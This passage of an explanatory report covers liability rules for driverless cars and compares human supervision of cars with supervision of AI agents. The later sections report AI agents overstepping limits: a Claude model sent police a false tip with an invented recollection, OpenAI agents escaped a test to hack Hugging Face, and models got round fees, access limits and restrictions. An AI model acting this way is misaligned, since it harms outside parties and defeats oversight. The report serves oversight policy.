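Claims against manufacturers are also becoming easier in the European Union. A new directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a product was defective if the company withholds evidence they ordered it to disclose.

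Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person more explicitly. It calls someone in a position to drive a self-driving car the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, prosecutors can't charge that person with offences such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge still has duties such as insuring the car, and becomes responsible for the driving again after a handover or when the time allowed for one runs out. The company that obtained approval for the system answers to the regulator for how it drives, and commits a crime if it withholds important safety information or gives false information. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays victims first and can then claim from the company.

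The British act requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching average drivers, and harder to check because nobody has reliable crash data for careful drivers. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so the protection for users-in-charge is not yet available.

China issued its first Level 3 permits in December 2025. One covered a Changan model in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and the other covered an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Both were limited to certain roads. Only designated companies could run the cars, so private buyers could not use the systems. Under the pilot's rules, the company running the car compensates victims and can then claim from others who were responsible.

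In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on draft rules for automated driving, including driverless cars, and sent them to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, a company has to present a "safety case", an organised argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. It also has to have its safety management audited, and to keep monitoring and reporting how the cars perform on the road. This approach suits driverless cars better than a fixed list of tests, because no list can include every situation the cars will meet.

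### Certify first, investigate later

In Europe an authority must normally approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. In the United States the manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards. These cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none requires a driverless system to pass a driving test. The federal regulator, NHTSA, relies mainly on its power to investigate defects and order recalls, which it usually uses only after something has gone wrong.

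The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi, tests this arrangement because some federal standards assume a car has conventional controls. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, as Zoox did, but a standard exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab complies with every applicable standard.

NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026 to examine the technical data behind this certification. It is asking in particular how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards don't apply to a car with no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The audit is not a finding that the Cybercab breaks the rules. Texas had registered more than a thousand Cybercabs by late November, so an adverse finding would affect far more cars than the few Tesla started with. NHTSA is also considering a petition over alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones.

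States decide who may drive on their roads and on what conditions, so they also issue permits for driverless cars. California requires separate permits to operate the cars and to charge passengers. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to obtain state authorisation, which the state grants largely on the basis of the companies' own statements that their cars meet the law's conditions. The District of Columbia does not yet allow driverless services, and a bill to allow them stalled in committee in November 2026 amid arguments about jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

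In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because nobody was driving. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no fine, but the state can use it when reviewing the company's permit. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law.

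### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies nationwide and sets the current crash-reporting thresholds, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| Most serious result of the crash | Partial automation (Level 2) | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
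| A vehicle needed a tow | No report | Report within five days |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | No report | Report the following month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report the following month |

A Waymo that scrapes a bollard can therefore appear in the federal data, while a supervised Tesla that needs a tow may not. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA says driverless systems need more oversight because they do all the driving. It expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for driverless systems and 3,700 for Level 2, although there are far more Level 2 cars on the road.

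NHTSA declined a request to drop Level 2 systems from the order, saying crash reports on them had informed many investigations. It also declined to collect mileage, because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and not to compare companies' safety. Companies can ask to keep the crash narrative and the software version confidential, as Tesla does.

Companies have also sometimes reported Level 2 systems as driverless ones, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still correcting these errors in the data.

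A company only has to report crashes it learns about, whether from the car itself, a lawsuit or a news story. A carmaker whose cars send back little crash data, such as Ford, therefore has less to report than Tesla. Under the rule, a company that hides a crash faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation and about $139 million for a related series, but there is no penalty for failing to collect the data. Requiring every car with partial automation to report serious crashes automatically would remove the advantage of collecting less data.

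The order lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

### What Congress has not settled

The United States still has no federal law specifically for driverless cars. The leading proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety standards, override state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supported the bill, while unions resisted it. A House subcommittee approved it in February 2026. Under a draft discussed at a January hearing, manufacturers would have to submit a safety case to NHTSA but could certify it themselves, Smart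 Cities Dive reported.

The full House Committee on Energy and Commerce did not reach agreement on the bill. Its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) records the votes it held in May on other bills, including one on motor vehicles with no major provisions on driverless cars.

Legislation on driverless lorries got further. In May, the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that included rules for them. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill, which, despite the title, only the committee had passed. Manufacturers would have to show that a driverless lorry was at least as safe as one with a human driver, and a person would have to be aboard if it carried hazardous materials. Time that remote workers spent monitoring a lorry would count towards their legal driving hours, and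 they would have to work in the United States. If Congress applied that location rule to taxis, Waymo could not keep using remote workers in the Philippines.

Congress then ran short of time. It extended existing transport programmes only until 11 December 2026, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). After the November elections, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) urged the new Congress to abandon the bill and write another.

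### Who gains from a better safeguard

Who is liable for a crash affects how much a carmaker gains by preventing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better driver monitoring would cost a carmaker $50 million and prevent crashes that do $100 million of harm. If drivers are liable for all the harm, the carmaker saves nothing by installing it. If the carmaker pays for a third of the harm, as with the compensatory damages in Benavides, it saves $33 million, for a net loss of $17 million. If it pays for all the harm, it has a net gain of $50 million.

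Punitive damages can make a company pay a large sum even when a jury assigns it a small share of the blame. The Benavides jury valued the harm from the crash at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. But such verdicts are rare, and the award is less than half of what FSD subscriptions could bring Tesla in a quarter. The award is therefore unlikely to change Tesla's design decisions unless the company expects more like it.

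A driverless taxi company has a stronger reason to measure its mistakes, because it can't leave a human supervisor to bear the consequences, but it has less reason to disclose them. Waymo publishes its mileage but not how often its cars ask for help, and Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of its 2023 crash. Companies therefore need a separate duty to report, with penalties for omissions.

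### Could strict duties delay safer cars?

Opponents of strict duties argue that these duties can lead to deaths by delaying a safer product. In its brief, the Chamber calls large verdicts an "innovation tax" and says Tesla might have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) blames lawyers who profit from crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, wrote in its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard".

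Delaying cars with a safety record like Waymo's could lead to hundreds more injury crashes a year, if people drove the same miles themselves. Waymo's cars were driving about 200 million miles a year in the first half of 2026. Based on the lowest and highest human crash rates discussed earlier, human drivers would have about 170 to 630 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over that distance. The argument against delay is much weaker for supervised systems, whose safety benefit is still unproven.

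Making a company pay for its crashes need not delay a safer car if courts charge companies and people similar amounts for similar harm, since fewer crashes should then mean lower costs. But suppose human drivers cause ten crashes and their insurers pay $50,000 for each, a total of $500,000. A driverless fleet causes only two over the same distance, but juries make its wealthy owner pay $1 million for each. The owner of the safer fleet pays four times as much as the insurers. Limits on punitive damages would reduce this problem, as would making human drivers carry enough insurance to cover the harm they do.

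Germany has had a detailed law on driverless cars since 2021, yet Waymo planned only to begin testing there in autumn 2026, when it already had thousands of taxis in the United States. This is weak evidence for opponents of regulation, because Waymo is an American company that started near its engineers and spent years on each step. Britain and Germany will provide better evidence once companies with a proven service have applied to run it there.

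## What the contest suggests for more general AI

Companies that build general AI face a choice like the one carmakers faced. They can make tools that help a person do a job, or agents, which are programs that carry out a whole task through a series of actions such as running commands or filling in web forms. Some economists and computer scientists favour an augmentation-first policy, which means building AI to assist people before, or instead of, building it to act without them. These are quite different policies. Tesla follows the first by selling supervised driving, which it expects to develop into driverless driving. A carmaker that stopped at automatic emergency braking would be following the second.

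### Wages, bargaining power and control

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known economic case for augmentation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argues that researchers who try to copy human abilities end up building substitutes for workers. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. An employer with a good substitute can do without the worker, who then loses bargaining power and eventually political influence. If the machine instead helps the worker do something new, the employer still needs the worker and has to pay for the work. A government could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money, but people who lived on that money would have little power to stop a later government from cutting it off.

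Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more wealth than automation. He imagines engineers in ancient Greece automating every job of their time, from herding sheep to making clay pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pots, but nothing close to modern living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services.

Brynjolfsson thinks companies automate more than is good for society, partly because it is easy to swap a machine for a worker and measure the saving. American taxes add to the incentive. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He wants to remove this bias without slowing technology down.

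He cites Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo for the point about taxes. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier described a race between inventions that take tasks away from workers and inventions that create new tasks for them. Workers' share of income falls if automation outpaces the creation of new tasks. With David Autor and Simon Johnson, Acemoglu has since argued for AI that gives workers such as nurses and electricians expertise they would otherwise lack.

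Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more concerned with control. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), which the blog ayjay quotes, they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and compare it to electricity and the internet. As O'Reilly summarises their argument, the pace of adoption matters more than the pace of invention, and adoption is slow because people and institutions have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, which includes audits and automatic fail-safes as well as human approval of what a system does.

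Evidence from driver assistance and driverless cars can test the argument about control much better than the argument about wages, because most people drive without pay and driverless fleets are still too small to show much about taxi drivers' incomes.

Driving also shows how hard it is to separate technologies that replace people from those that augment them. A driverless taxi replaces its driver, but it gives a blind passenger a new ability. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of putting robots behind the tills. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) asks in reply whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and calls the distinction "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that the line can be hard to draw in practice, which is partly why he prefers training and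 tax changes to rules about particular technologies.

### Competition and the nominal supervisor

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think developers have no real choice between building agents that automate entire jobs and building tools that only assist people. In their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written", they argue that AI able to replace workers outright will be more competitive, so somebody will build it whatever any one company decides. The founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

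Mechanize does not expect every job to disappear at once. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, it compares AI to the compilers that turn a programmer's text into machine instructions. Compilers already write nearly all machine code, and programmers still have work.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the founders' determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. The history of cars partly supports this. The carmakers' 2016 pledge put automatic emergency braking in nearly every new car years before any federal deadline. Competition pushed Ford and GM away from driverless taxis for a while, because they could sell supervised systems instead. But neither the pledge nor the retreat stopped driverless cars, and Tesla, Waymo, GM and Ford all still intend to remove the driver. People seem to have had real influence over the order and pace of development,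 but much less over whether companies would try to replace the driver.

Critics of the augmentation-first approach also argue that a nominal human supervisor can be worse than none. In 2018 Uber relied on a safety driver in Tempe and switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg. This doesn't mean the same car should have driven with an empty seat. The danger is that a company with a person at the wheel finds it easier to leave out an automatic safeguard, and can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

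Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal therefore depends on whether people can control AI in the jobs they would be given. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on this from fields other than driving.

### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results.

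Both reviews measure differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations is 5 points.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
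| Person with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

Only 171 of the 2026 results could be used for the bottom row, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself.

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 review found that the outcome depended heavily on which was more capable. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

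One experiment in the 2024 review shows both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

If the same holds for cars, a supervisor helps most while the software drives worse than the person, but helps less as the software improves and could even make the driving worse. Tesla compares supervised driving with manual driving, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. To learn whether the supervisor still helps, Tesla would need to compare supervised driving with what the car would have done alone.

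The experiments are an imperfect guide to oversight because they mostly measure average performance on ordinary cases. Supervisors are there to prevent rare disasters, so safety depends on whether they notice when the AI is badly wrong. An airline might accept a pilot who makes routine flights slightly less smooth if the same pilot prevents a crash.

Studies outside driving also suggest that people don't reliably catch an AI's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on human judgment and AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with advice from what they believed was an AI. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience protected them only partly. In a study by Dell'Acqua, also covered in the review, recruiters with a better AI read job applications less carefully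 and performed worse than those with a deliberately flawed one. Google's commuters and the drivers in the complacency experiments behaved similarly.

Dividing the work seems more promising. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had tried a fixed division of work, and their combined result was inconclusive. The 2026 finding is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

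### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the best data on how people supervise an AI agent. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could also let it proceed without asking.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that experienced users give an AI agent more freedom. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

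In cars, by contrast, drivers grew more distracted over a month. Experienced programmers may have learned to ignore routine steps and look out for trouble. A more mundane possibility is that an agent gives its user more to interrupt when it no longer stops to ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, also acknowledges that some users may have been changing default settings they disliked. None of these figures shows whether people interrupted the agent at the right moments.

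An experiment Anthropic published that August tested this directly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They then ran the same commands past an automated check, a separate program that blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

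| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People were therefore a poor backup for the check as well as a poor first defence, since they refused only about 5% of the commands the check missed.

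They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check did equally well throughout.

This result is worse for human supervision than most of the driving experiments. Speed can explain why a driver fails to notice a closed lane at 70 mph, but Claude Code stopped and displayed the command, and most testers still approved it even though they had as much time as they liked.

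The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. It reported how many dangerous commands the check blocked but not how many harmless ones, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Data from real use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But these data share a weakness with Tesla's figures. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

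People were much less passive when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, programmers can judge a plan against what they know the software is supposed to do, whereas after dozens of requests to run commands, each new request looks much like the last.

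From 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This handover goes to someone who may have approved nothing for hours. A user who sees a request after a string of blocked actions might well pay more attention than the testers did, but the experiment didn't cover this. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

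### Eighty-one days

Other agents work with no one watching at the time. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes its message, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

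Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

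Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. No supervisor stopped the tip, but an automatic filter did, though nobody had designed it with AI agents in mind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip among several kinds of unintended action and says the known cases had minimal real-world effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

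A false tip in a police inbox is harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves a damaged car in the road and usually someone to complain about it. The tip looks like any other, so to find it, even a diligent supervisor would have had to know which of thousands of ordinary-looking actions to examine.

### What governments mean by control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that Britain wants the G20 countries to adopt as a "Manchester Compact". One is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI useful and out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

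Burnham was responding to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the directors of the government institute warned him about the growing risks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as saying that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". The directors also said that AI companies increasingly use AI to build new models. OpenAI valued one month's use of its research agents at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

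The driver of a Level 2 car has to notice when the machine is going wrong and step in. The driving record and Anthropic's experiment both suggest that people will often do the same job badly if governments leave it to whoever happens to be using an AI system.

But governments can keep control in other ways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the cars left them. The state could do this because it knew about the failures and had authority over the permit. Germany's technical supervisors can likewise switch off a driverless car without watching it constantly. In both cases, people decide what the machine may do and can stop it without having to approve each maneuver.

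Such control depends on officials finding out what has gone wrong. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of the science committee asked what companies have to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. A reporting duty like the one carmakers have under the Standing General Order would help, though Ford's case showed that a company can't report problems it hasn't noticed.

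### Six conditions that helped driverless cars

Several features of driving let Waymo take the driver out of its cars and show fewer injury crashes. Other uses of AI share these features to very different degrees. The table compares a driverless taxi with a narrow software service that reads screening mammograms for a hospital, and with a general agent that can use a computer and the internet.

| Condition | Driverless taxi | Mammogram software | General agent |
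|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Yes, with gaps | Yes | No, unless its user restricts it |
| Countable harm with a human baseline | Yes for injuries, barely for deaths | Yes, after a delay | Only for a few tasks |
| A safe way to stop | Usually | Yes | Often, if it stops before it acts |
| Errors that stay local | Usually | Usually | No |
| Staged widening | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| One accountable operator | Yes | Partly | Seldom |

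Waymo limits its cars to certain streets, and a hospital can limit software to one kind of image from machines it has tested. A general agent is useful because people can ask it to do almost anything. Its user can still limit it, for example by giving it access to one folder and no internet connection, which makes the agent more like a narrow service. The Philadelphia test did the opposite by sending the model to random pages. A list of forbidden actions is also not enough to set a boundary, since Anthropic's list was sensible but omitted the action that mattered.

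Researchers can count driverless cars' injury crashes per million miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers. For mammograms, they can count missed cancers and false alarms, although some missed cancers take years to appear. General AI agents have no standard unit of work, like the mile, for measuring how often they cause harm. Anthropic graded harm in coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, which is a reasonable start, but nobody knows how often human programmers would have caused harm of the same severity. For many other tasks, such as advising a company on strategy, people may never agree on whether the result was harmful.

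Stopping is sometimes easier for an agent than for a car. A coding agent that pauses for an hour has no traffic behind it, while Waymo's stationary car near the Golden Gate Bridge led to a serious crash. Mammogram software can pass a difficult image to a radiologist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar arrangement for its tests, in which an automated check blocks a model's attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. But stopping can't undo an email the agent has sent or a password it has published. Anthropic also says most of the unintended actions it found were "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop.

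A car crash harms the people nearby, and a misread mammogram harms one patient. Both kinds of system can also fail in many places at once if they share faulty software, as Apollo Go's taxis did in Wuhan. But a single run of a general agent can do damage far away. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had asked it to attack a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic said that in a separate group of incidents, its models had stayed focused on the exercise and never tried to hide what they did.

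Waymo adds one city at a time, and a health service could add one hospital at a time. AI companies can release a model to a few customers first or give it more permissions in steps. Anthropic made its automated check the default for some Claude Code customers in August and was extending it to most of its apps by the end of October. But each of those steps covered a huge variety of work, while Waymo's move from Phoenix to San Francisco changed mainly the streets. Expanding in stages helps only if somebody measures the harm before the next stage, which is hard when the harm can't be counted.

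Waymo owns the cars, writes the software and employs or hires the remote workers, so there is little doubt about who answers for a crash. A hospital and its software supplier would share responsibility for a missed cancer. For a general agent, responsibility may be spread across the company that trained the model, another that built a product on it, and the customer who gave the instruction. In Philadelphia, Anthropic filled all three roles, and the false tip still went unreported for 81 days. An operator that is solely accountable has a reason to look for errors, but it may not find them.

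Based on this comparison, a company with a narrow AI service could reasonably follow Waymo's method by limiting what the service does, measuring its errors against those of human workers, and removing the person once its record was good enough. Most general agents don't yet meet the conditions for this method. Keeping a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem either, because without a way to count harm, nobody can tell whether the supervisor is preventing any.

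### Three designs called augmentation

People who recommend augmentation often have different designs in mind. Each keeps a human involved, but in a very different role. The person may do the work while the machine checks it, direct the work while the machine advises, or watch while the machine does the work.

| Design | In a car | With general AI | Evidence from driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine checks the person | Automatic emergency braking | Software that stops a doctor from prescribing a dangerous dose | Strong: about half as many rear-end crashes |
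| Person directs, machine advises | Collision and lane warnings | A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis | Mixed: warnings help less than braking |
| Person watches the machine | Partial automation | A user who approves an agent's actions | Weak: no proven benefit from early systems |

The driving record clearly supports having the machine check the person. This design works best when engineers can define the emergency precisely, as they can with a closing gap between two cars or a dose above the maximum. They can't define a bad business decision as precisely, so this kind of check would cover only part of what people want from general AI.

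Advice from a machine has a more modest record. In the IIHS and PARTS studies, collision warnings alone prevented about half as many rear-end crashes as automatic braking did, and lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect. A warning helps only if the driver takes it in and responds correctly. Likewise, in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. The advice helped people on average, but they often ignored good advice or followed bad advice. A warning about one hazard is much simpler than advice on what to do, so the driving studies are weak evidence about chatbots.

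Evidence from driving gives reasons for caution about having people supervise machines, but it doesn't support a firm verdict. Tesla's figures are more favourable, but they don't establish that its system is the reason. In emergency braking, the machine monitors the human, so its success is not evidence for asking people to approve an AI agent's actions, where the human monitors the machine.

In Waymo's remote assistance, the machine does the work and requests help from a person when it detects a problem, which fits none of the three. The automated check in Claude Code is different again, because one program checks another and a person is involved only after repeated blocks. Both need less human involvement than partial automation, and neither requires anyone to stay alert through hours of routine. Both also have the weakness that Waymo's cars showed at freeway roadworks, which is that a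 machine won't alert anyone to a problem it doesn't detect.

### Objections to learning from one industry

People have drawn lessons for AI from cars before, with mixed success. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars* noted that cars had gained cruise control and lane assistance in small steps, and concluded that AI in business would be "about augmentation, not replacement". Emergency braking spread as that reasoning would suggest, but Waymo got to driverless taxis by giving up on driver assistance, and its cars replace the driver. Anyone drawing lessons from the industry in 2026 could also choose only the examples that support their view.

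Drivers have unusually little time to respond, whereas a lawyer can spend an afternoon checking a contract that an AI drafted. Bainbridge thought that time to respond was decisive for whether an operator could take over, so it is fair to object to applying takeover times from driving to office work. The objection is weaker against the complacency research, since Anthropic's testers had time and didn't use it. The lawyer would also run short of time if an agent produced a hundred contracts in an afternoon.

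Evidence from cars can't test Brynjolfsson's claim about new kinds of work, because a taxi provides the same trip whether or not a person drives it. If AI helps a biologist run experiments that nobody could have run before, there is no earlier human performance to compare with and perhaps no job to replace. The driving record is most relevant to tasks that people already do and would like done more safely or cheaply.

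The contest has produced only one clear success, Waymo. Cruise failed with broadly the same method, so nobody can say how much of Waymo's success came from removing the driver and how much came from Alphabet's money, an early start or good engineering.

Another objection is that general AI may develop in ways that no earlier technology did. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most big decisions, and doubts that "normal" describes this. If that happened, the executive would formally direct the company but in practice approve what the AI proposed, much as the driver of a Level 2 car is formally in charge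 of it.

The most important difference between driverless cars and general AI agents may be that a car doesn't look for a way round its limits. When Waymo's software can't find a path through roadworks, it may stop in a bad place or drive into a closed lane by mistake, but it won't use resources it wasn't given to finish the trip. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had communicated through a message board they weren't supposed to use, and Claude models have got round fees and access limits to complete a task. Designers of general agents therefore have to plan not only for system failures and inattentive people, as designers of driving automation have, but also for a system that tries to get round its safeguards. The crash records don't show how well a human supervisor would cope with that.
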